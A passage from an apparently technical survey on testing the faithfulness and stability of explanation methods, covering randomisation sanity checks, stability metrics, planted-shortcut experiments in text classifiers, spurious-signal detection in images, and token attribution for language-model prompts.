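Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Their Smooth MPRT averages each explanation over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before measuring similarity. Gradient-based methods lost some of their advantage, as expected if noise had helped them. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Most of the gap must have some other cause, or come from noise that averaging doesn't remove.

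Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and does without a similarity measure. It compares the complexity $\xi$ of the explanation before randomisation, $e$, with that of the explanation afterwards, $\hat{e}$:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Complexity here is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly. An increase in complexity from 2 to 3 gives a result of 0.5. The idea is that a random network's explanation should be less orderly than a trained network's.

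Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best. None produced maps as disordered as random scores, even for fully random networks, and they conclude that all ten underperform. This conclusion is too harsh, because Adebayo and colleagues showed that even a single convolutional layer with random weights can produce gradients that trace edges, so a faithful map of a random network need not be noise.

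The formula also does not compare the two maps with each other. If randomisation moved the highlighted pixels from a bird to the sky but left the distribution of scores unchanged, the result would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely.

### What a pass can establish

An explanation can depend on every weight in a network and still be wrong. Reversing the sign of every score in the plain gradient leaves the rank correlation between the trained and random networks' maps unchanged. By that measure, the reversed gradient passes whenever the original does, even though a loan applicant who followed it would do the opposite of what helps.

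The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. The ResNet example shows that the condition is necessary only if the randomisation changes something that the explanation is supposed to describe. Failures are more useful than passes, because if a method returns the same map for a trained and a random network whose behaviour clearly differs, a developer has good reason not to debug with that map. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the checks to rule methods out for particular tasks.

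### Repeated runs and small changes to the input

Stability tests instead check that the explanation stays the same when nothing important has changed. The simplest version runs a method twice on the same model and input. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients return identical scores because neither involves a random step. LIME's scores vary because it fits a linear function to randomly altered copies of the input.

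Ordinary regression theory gives the approximate size of this variation. Suppose each word is present in a copy with probability 1/2, all copies have equal weight, and $\sigma$ is the typical error of the best linear function. With $m$ copies, the standard deviation of a word's score from run to run is about

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

For the OR and AND models, the best linear function is wrong by 0.25 on every mask. The standard deviation of a word's score is therefore about 0.05 with 100 copies and 0.005 with 10,000. Both words have a true score of 0.5, so which one ranks first is random. Words the model ignores get scores near zero instead of exactly zero, and one of them may rank third in one run and disappear from the list in the next.

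Quadrupling the number of copies halves the variation. If the model is exactly linear in the words, $\sigma$ is zero and the scores don't vary once there are enough copies to fit them. Users can also fix the starting point of the random-number generator, which makes all runs identical without making the scores more accurate.

Other tests measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, use a score called sensitivity, where $g(x)$ is the list of attribution scores, $e$ is the change to the input and $r$ is its largest permitted size:

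$$\max_{\lVert e \rVert \le r} \lVert g(x + e) - g(x) \rVert$$

Lower sensitivity is better, but a program that gives every pixel a score of 1 gets the best possible score, zero, for any model. Stability alone therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Kowsar and colleagues compared eleven methods using six metrics. On one network, Grad-CAM and a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad tied for average rank, although their sensitivities were 0.40 and 0.15, respectively. The researchers recommend measuring stability and faithfulness separately.

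Sometimes an accurate explanation has to be unstable. The function that rises until $x = 1$ and then stays flat has a slope of 1 just below that point and 0 just above it. The output of a method that reports the slope must jump there, because a smooth change would include slopes that the function doesn't have.

Passing both kinds of test would not be enough either. A program could feed a network's weights into a random-number generator and assign the resulting numbers to the pixels as scores. The scores would be the same in every run and for every picture, and would change completely if someone randomised the weights, but they would contain no information about which pixels the network used. Stability under accidental changes also doesn't protect an explanation from deliberate ones, and Adebayo and colleagues note that people can manipulate explanations.

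### Retraining and equally accurate models

Retraining changes the model, so an explanation that changes afterward may be correct. Equally good models can rely on different members of a group of correlated features, as the two copies of income showed. In Elangovan and Ting's chest X-ray experiment, the networks also improved between the two measurements. Most of their layers were still fixed at the first measurement, and further training had adjusted deeper layers by the second. The comparison used only images that the networks classified correctly both times, but they may still have used different evidence each time.

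Elangovan and Ting treat stability as a property of the model and the explanation method together. They compare claiming stability without naming the method to claiming statistical significance without naming the test. The effect of the method can be larger for particular diseases than the averages suggest. For InceptionV3 on COVID-19 images, the overlap between the earlier and later maps was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

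Their data suggest that even naming the model and the method is not enough. Besides overlap, they measured the correlation between the full heat maps:

| Method | Network | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 |
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
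| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

With either method, the three networks' ranking by correlation is the reverse of their ranking by overlap. Overlap depends only on which pixels score above a threshold, so two maps can cover the same area but distribute their scores within it differently. Anyone claiming that an explanation is stable also needs to name the similarity measure.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) compares explanations across separately trained models. Metamorphic testing is a software-testing technique for programs whose correct output is unknown. Testers check relations that should hold between several outputs instead of checking each output individually. The main relation here is that if one feature has a larger score than another, ignoring signs, then moving the first by a fixed amount should change the model's output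 more than moving the second.

The researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models that predict Californian house prices from eight features and 27 that predict red wine quality from eleven. The 85 models came from six families, but all 16 housing models were boosted trees, so the housing results cover little variety in model type.

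| | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between scores and changes in output | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Inputs where the top feature failed to change the output more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Pairs of models with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 1% |

Random scores would give a rank correlation of about zero. Spieker and colleagues attribute the lower values for wine to its eleven correlated chemical features. That is plausible, but the two datasets differ in other ways, including size.

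Spieker and colleagues' test measures how strongly the output responds to each feature. A Shapley value is not meant to report that, so the correlations are not evidence that LIME is more faithful than SHAP. In the earlier loan example, SHAP with a baseline of zero would correctly rank open loans above missed payments, but its ranking would get a correlation of −1 because one more missed payment changes the score more than one more loan does. The test is reasonable for users who read LIME or SHAP scores as measures of sensitivity, and on the wine data such users would often be wrong with either method.

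LIME's top feature was almost always the same across models. Most stability measures would rate this result as excellent, but Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really dominates in all the models or LIME fails to show differences between them. When SHAP gave different top features for two models, the researchers checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. This was not true in 76% of the housing cases and 66% of the wine cases. They suspect that many of the differences come from SHAP and not from the models. But the feature with the largest Shapley value is not necessarily the one the model is most sensitive to, so some of the differences may be real.

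## Experiments in which the important features are known in advance

Removal and randomisation tests are run without knowing which features the model relies on. Researchers can create a case where this is known by planting a feature that decides the label in the training data and checking that the trained model relies on it. They then see whether an explanation method ranks that feature first. Sarpong and Commey consider this design important because it establishes what the model relies on, something that words marked by human annotators can't do.

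### Planting shortcuts in text

Bastings and colleagues designed their test for developers who want to find shortcuts. Real classifiers learn them. BERT models trained on film reviews, for example, largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

1. Choose a rule, for instance that a review containing the token "#1" is positive and one containing "#0" is negative. Neither token occurs in the original data, so there are no counterexamples.
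2. Copy some real examples, insert the tokens at random positions and set each label by the rule, whatever the text says. Add these copies to the original data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data.
4. Test both models on new examples that all contain the shortcut.
5. Compute attributions for the model with the shortcut and see how highly they rank the planted tokens.

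The researchers used three rules. Under the single-token rule, "#0" or "#1" decides the label by itself. Under the token-in-context rule, either token decides the label only if a third special token is also present. Under the ordered-pair rule, both "#0" and "#1" are present, and the label depends on which comes first. The last two rules imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" means little by itself. For these two rules, the researchers also inserted lone special tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, to train the model not to react to one token alone.

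They applied each rule to three datasets: SST2 (sentences of about 20 tokens from film reviews), IMDB (whole reviews, about ten times as long), and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic). They trained a BERT model and an LSTM for each of the nine combinations of rule and dataset.

On the test examples with shortcuts, every model trained on mixed data was at least 99.7% accurate. The models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the rest of the text did not help predict these labels. Averaged over the three rules, accuracy on ordinary examples fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

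Other words may still influence a model that passes these checks. Suppose a model adds 5 points for the planted token and between −1 and 1 for each of four ordinary words. The planted token always decides the label, but an ordinary word such as "superb" still contributes something. The test requires only that the planted token contribute most. Bastings and colleagues also tried examples in which the token always contradicted the original label, so that it had to overrule the rest of the text, and got very similar results.

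The design also avoids much of the earlier problem of methods measuring different quantities. In the model that gives the planted token 5 points, the slope, the drop after deletion and the Shapley value all rank that token first, so a difference in definitions of importance can't explain why a method ranks it tenth.

### Precision, rank and the results for BERT

Let $D$ be the set of test examples, $k$ the number of planted tokens in each, $\text{gt}(x)$ the planted tokens in example $x$ and $\text{top}_r(x)$ the $r$ tokens with the highest scores. Bastings and colleagues use two metrics:

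$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{gt}(x)|}{k}$$

$$\text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \min\{r : \text{gt}(x) \subseteq \text{top}_r(x)\}$$

Precision is the share of planted tokens among the top $k$. Mean rank is how far down the list a developer has to read, on average, to find all of them. (The paper's formula for mean rank has a set difference reversed, but its text gives this meaning.) If a method ranks two planted tokens 1st and 13th, precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank is 13. A perfect method has a precision of 1 and a mean rank of $k$. Random scores reached a precision of at most 0.10.

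The table gives precision for BERT. Logits are the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities.

| Method | Range over nine models | SST2, single token | IMDB, token in context | Toxicity, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.0 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies, deleted words replaced by the unknown-word token | 0.59–1.0 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
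| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline, logits | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline, logits | 0.29–0.59 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Gradient, mean of components, logits | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The simplest method found nearly all the planted tokens, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline found the single token in SST2 only 29% of the time. Computing 1,000 gradients instead of 100 along the line from the baseline to the input made almost no difference. Using a mask token as the baseline instead of zero raised the rate to 71%.

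The top and bottom rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce each token's vector to one number. Taking the mean lets positive and negative components cancel, and in BERT it may leave nothing but rounding error. One of BERT's first steps computes the average of each token vector's components and subtracts it from each one. Adding the same amount to every component therefore changes nothing, so the components of a gradient computed before this step must sum to zero. Bastings and colleagues don't discuss this explanation, but they do trace a failure in earlier work to choices like taking the mean. Pouya Pezeshkpour and others had used means for both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and found planted tokens in SST2 only 12–13% of the time.

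Computing gradients from probabilities instead of logits did not change how the gradient norms ranked the tokens, because the conversion multiplies the gradients of all tokens in an example by the same factor. For Integrated Gradients, the factor varies along the line from the baseline to the input, so the ranking can change. With the mask baseline, precision on the single token in SST2 fell from 0.71 to 0.48.

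LIME's precision also depended on its settings. For the single token in Toxicity, it rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies to 1.0 with 3,000. For the token in context in SST2, it was 0.88 when the unknown-word token replaced deleted words and 0.62 when the mask token did. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because BERT's training on the task included the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

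### A different winner for LSTMs

On the LSTMs, gradient times input always found the planted token when the rule used only one. Its precision on the two-token rules ranged from 0.92 down to 0.35, a weakness that tests on single tokens alone would have missed. The lowest precision was for the token-in-context rule in IMDB, where the mean rank was 212, so a developer would typically have had to read very far down the list to find both tokens.

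The L2 norm, which did very well on BERT, had a precision of 0.50 to 0.56 on the LSTMs' two-token rules. On the single token in Toxicity, its precision was 0.37 but its mean rank was 2, so a developer reading the top five words would usually have found the planted token even when it wasn't first. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy than an LSTM's.

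They recommend the L2 norm to people who use BERT and want to know whether a simple combination of tokens decides the label. The evidence supports that narrow advice. All the figures come from one training run and one saved checkpoint per model, so a small difference, such as 0.99 against 0.96, may be due to chance. The large gaps are more trustworthy because they recur across nine BERT models.

The developer puzzled by "eastwood" therefore has a reason to give some weight to the L2 norm, which put the name first. However, the norm doesn't show whether the name counted for or against the predicted label. Experiments with planted tokens only check whether the token ranks near the top, while Madsen and colleagues' masking test rewards a method for getting the sign right, which may be why Integrated Gradients did better than the plain gradient on that test.

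### Signals that the user does not suspect

Checking the rank of a planted token requires knowing which token to look for, and a developer searching for an unknown fault lacks that knowledge. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for diagnosing knee arthritis from X-rays. She hasn't been told that the network relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image.

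The researchers trained such networks on hand X-rays, where the task was to judge bone age, on knee X-rays and on photographs of dogs. They planted a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the pictures of one class. To verify that a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the linked class $j$:

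$$\text{spurious score} = P\big[f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big]$$

They called a network spurious if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then used SSIM, the patch-by-patch measure of similarity from the randomisation tests, to compare heat maps. These are some of the results for the tag:

| Maps compared | Hands, plain gradient | Hands, Guided Backprop | Dogs, plain gradient | Dogs, Guided Backprop |
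|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on a tagged picture, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Normal network on a tagged picture, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal network, both on an untagged picture | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The first row shows that the maps mark a visible tag when the network relies on it. Guided Backprop did best here, although it had failed the randomisation tests. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored about the same as the plain gradient on hands and somewhat higher on dogs. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

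The second row is more troubling, because the normal network's maps also mark the tag. For dogs, the normal network's plain gradient resembled the ideal map more closely than the spurious network's did. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the network depends on it. Some of these false alarms may be partly correct, since a network can count as normal even if the tag changes its probabilities, as long as the tag rarely changes the predicted class. Even then, the dependence is much weaker than the maps suggest.

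Once a developer suspects the tag, she can paste it into other pictures and compute the spurious score. This answers her question directly, so she no longer needs the heat map, which would be most useful before she suspects anything.

The third row covers that situation, in which the engineer looks at ordinary pictures without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. Their figures only partly support this, because a similarity of 0.37 is weak on their own scale, so the two networks' maps did look different. Their conclusion is probably still right, because an untagged picture contains no tag to highlight and the engineer has no normal network to compare with hers. Even if she had one, two separately trained networks could produce different maps without either having a fault.

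The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the network might rely on a spurious signal. One group saw only predictions. The others also saw the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, SmoothGrad maps, or the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user has defined with example pictures.

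| Median rating of the spurious network | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious network. TCAV requires someone to name the concept first, so it can't help with a signal that nobody has thought of. But calling SmoothGrad "ineffective" is slightly too harsh. Unwarned participants who saw its maps gave the normal network a median rating of 4 and the spurious one a median of 3, so the maps may have made them more doubtful of the spurious network, though not enough to reject it.

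*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations after all. It notes that there is no generally agreed method for comparing all types of explanation, and proposes a score for doing so.

Attribution methods can also fail on images without unusual artefacts. Adebayo and colleagues cite Joon Sik Kim and others, who built synthetic reasoning tasks with known answers and found that the methods often credited irrelevant features even in simple settings.

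### Ordinary names and weaker signals

An invented token that predicts the label perfectly is unusually easy to find. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead used actors' names in film reviews, pairing one name with positive reviews and another with negative ones. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to answer "A" for negative reviews and "B" for positive ones.

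The names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews, compared with one sixth of the examples in Bastings and colleagues' mixed data. The model classified 77% of reviews correctly with their original names, but its accuracy fell by 33 percentage points when the researchers replaced the name with the one linked to the opposite label. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a swapped name. Even a name that appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and matched its label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by four points.

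To test the attribution methods, the researchers used each of 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the name linked to negative reviews and once with a random name. They then checked whether the linked name got larger scores, ignoring signs. They used two measures of how well the scores separated the names. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen linked name outscores a randomly chosen other name, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cohen's $d$ is the gap between the two average scores, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, in units of their typical spread:

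$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

LIME and the researchers' own method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), both did better than Integrated Gradients on AUROC. HTA uses the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It picks the heads that push the output strongly towards one label and traces their input back to individual tokens. HTA matched LIME on AUROC and had a higher Cohen's $d$, which makes it easier to choose a threshold for flagging a name. It also needed one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000.

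Eshuijs and colleagues then switched off the heads that HTA had identified. Doing so reduced the accuracy loss from opposing names from 30 points to 6, with little effect on reviews that kept their original names. This is good evidence that the heads carried the shortcut, and it doesn't rely on comparing scores with a planted answer.

This experiment is a useful check on the earlier results, though it differs from them in several ways. The researchers compared the scores of names whose position they knew, which is easier than finding a name among all the words of a review. They also left out the L2 norm of the gradient, so they did not test whether its success on BERT extends to GPT-2. GPT-2 is also far smaller and older than current language models. Finally, the ground truth is less certain. Even with the name linked to negative reviews, the model classified 54% of positive reviews correctly.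 The name may have had little effect in some of those reviews, so a low score for it may be right.

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) examined SHAP values in 100 restaurant and business reviews with planted tokens. The tokens' average scores were smaller when their link to the labels was weaker in training. This supports SHAP's faithfulness, but it also means that success with a perfectly predictive token is a poor guide to how easily a developer would notice a weakly predictive one.

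Developers already act on such scores without testing them first. *DBR* (2025), a method for reducing language models' dependence on shortcuts, computes Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, takes the L2 norm for each token and treats the highest-scoring tokens as the shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues tested the zero baseline only with a dot product, and that combination did badly on BERT. The L2 norm may do better because positive and negative components can't cancel out, but checking this would require a test with a planted shortcut. High scores also don't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate evidence, such as the word "superb" in a film review, which should score highly.

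### When the planted answer may be wrong

A model can learn a different rule from the one the researchers planted. Under the token-in-context rule, "#0" or "#1" counts only if the third token is present. The third token is present in every test example, so a model that ignored it would still be 100% accurate. Bastings and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding lone tokens to the training data, but their reported accuracies would not show whether this worked.

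If a model relied on only one of the two tokens, a faithful attribution would rank that token first and might rank the other anywhere. Its precision would be about 0.5, and the method would look poor. The L2 norm scored exactly 0.50 on two of the three LSTMs trained with this rule. The method is probably at fault here, because LIME reached 0.84 on one of the same models, which suggests that the third token did affect the output. Deleting that token and running the model again would test this more directly.

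The rating "4/10" shows a similar problem in ordinary text. Eshuijs and colleagues found that HTA gives "10" a higher score than "4", because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't interpret the rating until it reaches the second number. A person marking the important word would more likely choose "4". HTA may correctly identify where the model makes its decision, but a test that accepted only "4" would penalise it. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that HTA could make the opposite error and credit the final full stop if a model combines information from the whole sentence there.

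*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) takes its ground truth from grammar rather than from planted features. In 29,000 examples, a language model has to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, and the attribution should identify the verb's subject. The attribution explains the difference between the model's outputs for the two forms of the verb. Both the text and the model are natural, but it is less certain which words the model uses. In "These keys to the cabinet are", for example, the subject is "keys", but a model could predict the plural from "these".

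Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, reversed the design by using data in which no feature predicted the label. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and assigned the labels at random. They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on these sequences ten times each. As expected, the models did no better than chance. If the attributions did not depend on position, each of the 20 positions would hold the top-scored token in about 5% of the test sequences.

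The plain gradient on ModernBERT was strongly biased towards the first position. Integrated Gradients selected positions more evenly but selected full stops more often than commas. A statistical test ruled out random noise as the explanation for the selections of all six methods, on every model and dataset.

These preferences may come from the network rather than the methods. A network that can't predict the labels still produces an output for every sequence, and that output may depend on the first token by an accident of training. Kamp and colleagues reply that if the model were the only source of bias, all methods would show the same bias on the same model. That holds only for methods that measure the same thing, and the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients don't. Kamp and colleagues' results still matter for tests with planted features. If researchers always inserted the token at the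 start of the text, a method that favours the first position would look excellent, so it is sensible to insert it at random positions, as Bastings and colleagues did.

Planting also tests only what is present in the input. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP and other attribution methods to features from sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activations down into parts that people can try to interpret. They used pairs of texts with a known small difference. The attributions identified the affected features with an AUROC of 0.792 when the difference was inserted sentiment, but only 0.520, barely above chance, when it was a deletion. These scores are for internal features, not words, but token attributions have a more basic problem with deletions because a missing word has no token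 to score. A method could find every planted token and still fail to explain why a model labels a comment toxic if the reason is that the comment lacks the word "please".

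## Finding the influential words in a language model's prompt

A chatbot writes its response one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Finding which words of the prompt influenced the response therefore requires first choosing what to explain, a choice that doesn't arise for a classifier with one label. Most methods then score every token, and people identify influential phrases from the highest scores.

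### Choosing a target

The simplest target is one next token. The model's output $f(x)$ is then the probability or logit of that token, and the earlier methods apply unchanged. For a whole response $y$ of $\ell$ tokens, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the log probabilities:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

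This score measures how likely the model still is to give its original answer word for word, so it can fall even when the meaning stays the same. For example, an altered prompt might make the model prefer "Houston is where she was born" to "She was born in Houston". Many commercial services also return only text, without probabilities. For these services, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model answer each altered prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the original.

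The choice of measure affects the explanation. On news summaries, attributions based on log probabilities had rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 with those based on five similarity measures. The attributions based on similarity measures correlated with each other at 0.68 to 0.95.

Sometimes there is no single output token that it makes sense to explain. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) had a model translate a line of Dante for which several quite different next words were plausible. Choosing one of them to explain would have been arbitrary, so they looked for the Italian words that most affected the whole distribution of next tokens.

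### Adding token scores up to phrases

People usually want to know about phrases or sentences, so software adds up the scores of the tokens in them. Write $\Delta(A)$ for the drop in the output when the group of tokens $A$ is removed. The sum of single-token drops misses the true drop by

$$\Delta(A) - \sum_{i \in A} \Delta(\{i\})$$

For the two words together, this is 1 in the OR model and −1 in the AND model. Long prompts contain larger groups of both kinds. Suppose a report gives a date five times and any one mention is enough for the model to repeat it, while another output depends on a three-word phrase and disappears if any word is missing. In both cases, removing the whole group lowers the output from 1 to 0.

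| Method | Each of five mentions | Sum | Each word of the phrase | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one item | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Linear fit, each item removed half the time | 1/16 | 5/16 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Shapley value | 1/5 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The Shapley sums match the effect of removing each group only because each group contains everything that affects the output. For two of the five mentions, the Shapley values add up to 0.4, but removing those two doesn't change the output.

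Adding signed scores causes another problem, because they can cancel out. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) gives the example of a negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive". If "positive" gets a score for one label and "little" a score for the other, the sum may be close to zero even though the phrase determines the label. Adding absolute values avoids this but favours long sentences. Thirty irrelevant tokens with scores of 0.01 add up to 0.3, which is more than the 0.27 from a decisive three-word phrase with 0.09 per word. Averaging the absolute values instead favours short sentences.

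### Gradient methods

Liu and colleagues define the influence of token $t$ as

$$\left\lVert v^{\top} \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $x_t$ is the token's embedding, $h$ is the vector from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, and $v$ is a direction in the space of $h$. As with the plain gradient, one backward pass is enough. The choice of $v$ sets the target:

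- In Semantic Scope, moving along $v$ raises the logit of one chosen token.
- In Fisher Scope, $v$ is the direction in which a small shift changes the probabilities most.
- In Temperature Scope, $v$ points along $h$ itself. A longer $h$ makes the distribution more sharply peaked, so the method finds tokens that affect the model's confidence.

Semantic Scope is the L2 norm of the plain gradient, which did so well at finding planted tokens in BERT.

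But a slope describes only tiny changes to an embedding, and swapping one word for another is a large change. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, therefore combine three quantities:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma K_i)$$

$M_i$ is the share of attention-weighted information that flows from token $i$ to the predicted token, and $K_i$ is how much the next-token probabilities change when token $i$ is masked. $S_i$ estimates curvature from second derivatives, which can be large even where the slope is zero. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.5 in the experiments.

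The only second derivatives in Pramanik and colleagues' formula for $S_i$ are those with respect to a token's own embedding, so the curvature term misses interactions between tokens, which they say it captures. In the AND model, $ab$, the second derivatives with respect to $a$ alone and $b$ alone are both zero, and the same holds for OR. The interaction is in the mixed derivative, which the formula leaves out. $K_i$ doesn't capture the interaction either, because masking one of five mentions changes nothing.

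### Removing text, from paragraphs down to words

Ablation means removing part of the prompt and running the model again. It shows how the output changes without that part, but a long prompt needs many runs. MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, needs fewer runs because it starts with large units of text.

1. Split the prompt into paragraphs or sentences and score each by ablation.
2. Pick the few units with the highest scores, provided that they exceed a threshold.
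3. Split only those into phrases or words, and score the mixture of large and small units again.

For a prompt of 20 sentences with 20 words each, removing every word in turn takes 400 runs. Scoring the sentences first and then splitting only the top three into words takes 97 runs. The first 20 score the sentences, and the other 77 score the 17 sentences left whole and the 60 words from the top three. MExGen can also use versions of LIME and SHAP that remove only a few units at a time.

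The researchers tested MExGen by removing the top-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for long texts, on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. It also did better than asking the model to rank the parts of its own prompt. With DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, the area under the curve on one set of news articles was 12.7 for MExGen's LIME version and 10.5 for the model's own ranking. On another set, the gap was smaller, at 14.1 and 13.5. The test favored MExGen because MExGen computed its scores from the same kind of deletions, using the same similarity measure.

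A method that starts with large units can miss repeated evidence. If two sentences both give the date and MExGen removes one sentence at a time, it gives both low scores and never splits them into smaller units.

### Predicting ablation from attention

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, pay for the ablations once and reuse what they learn. Their method, AT2, relies on attention weights, the numbers that set how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. Averaging the weights over all heads is an unreliable explanation, so AT2 learns how far to trust each head. The score of a piece of text $s$ is

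$$\tau(s) = \sum_{j} \theta_j \, a_j(s)$$

where $a_j(s)$ is the attention that head $j$ pays to the tokens in $s$ while the model writes the response. To find the coefficients $\theta_j$, the researchers took 2,000 examples, ran 32 random ablations of each, and fitted the coefficients so that the scores predicted the results. This costs about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, explaining a new response takes less than half the time of a single run.

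One test of AT2 removes the five top-scored pieces of the prompt and measures how much the log probability of the response falls. The other, the linear datamodeling score, removes random sets of pieces and computes the rank correlation between the actual probabilities and the predicted ones. Each prediction is the sum of the scores of the pieces that remain. AT2 roughly matched methods that run many ablations for each new response and clearly beat average attention and a gradient norm.

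This result is useful to someone who wants to know what removing parts of the prompt would do. It is weaker evidence that AT2 is faithful in any other sense, because AT2 learned from random ablations and the second test also consists of random ablations. That test also measures how well sums of scores predict the effects of ablation on average, so a method can pass even if it fails on the few groups of tokens that interact strongly.

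### Following influence through the model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering. If the first step uses a fact from the prompt and the answer uses only that step, the prompt may have little direct effect on the answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, observe that the usual procedure adds up direct effects and discards indirect ones, which their method, CAGE, includes.

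Suppose a prompt has two sentences, P1 and P2. An existing attribution method finds that step 1 draws 0.9 of its influence from P1 and 0.1 from P2, and that the answer draws 0.8 from step 1, 0.2 from P2 and nothing from P1. Counting only direct effects, P1 gets zero. CAGE multiplies along each path and adds up the paths, so P1 gets $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ and P2 gets $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$. If $A$ is the matrix of direct influences, the totals for all steps are

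$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

To make this work, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the influences on each step to add up to 1. A step that hardly depends on anything, such as "Let me think", therefore passes on as much influence as one that depends heavily on the prompt. Multiplying influences along a path also assumes that the answer uses the part of a step that came from the prompt sentence. If P1 supplied a name in step 1 and the answer uses only a number from that step, CAGE credits P1 with influence it didn't have.

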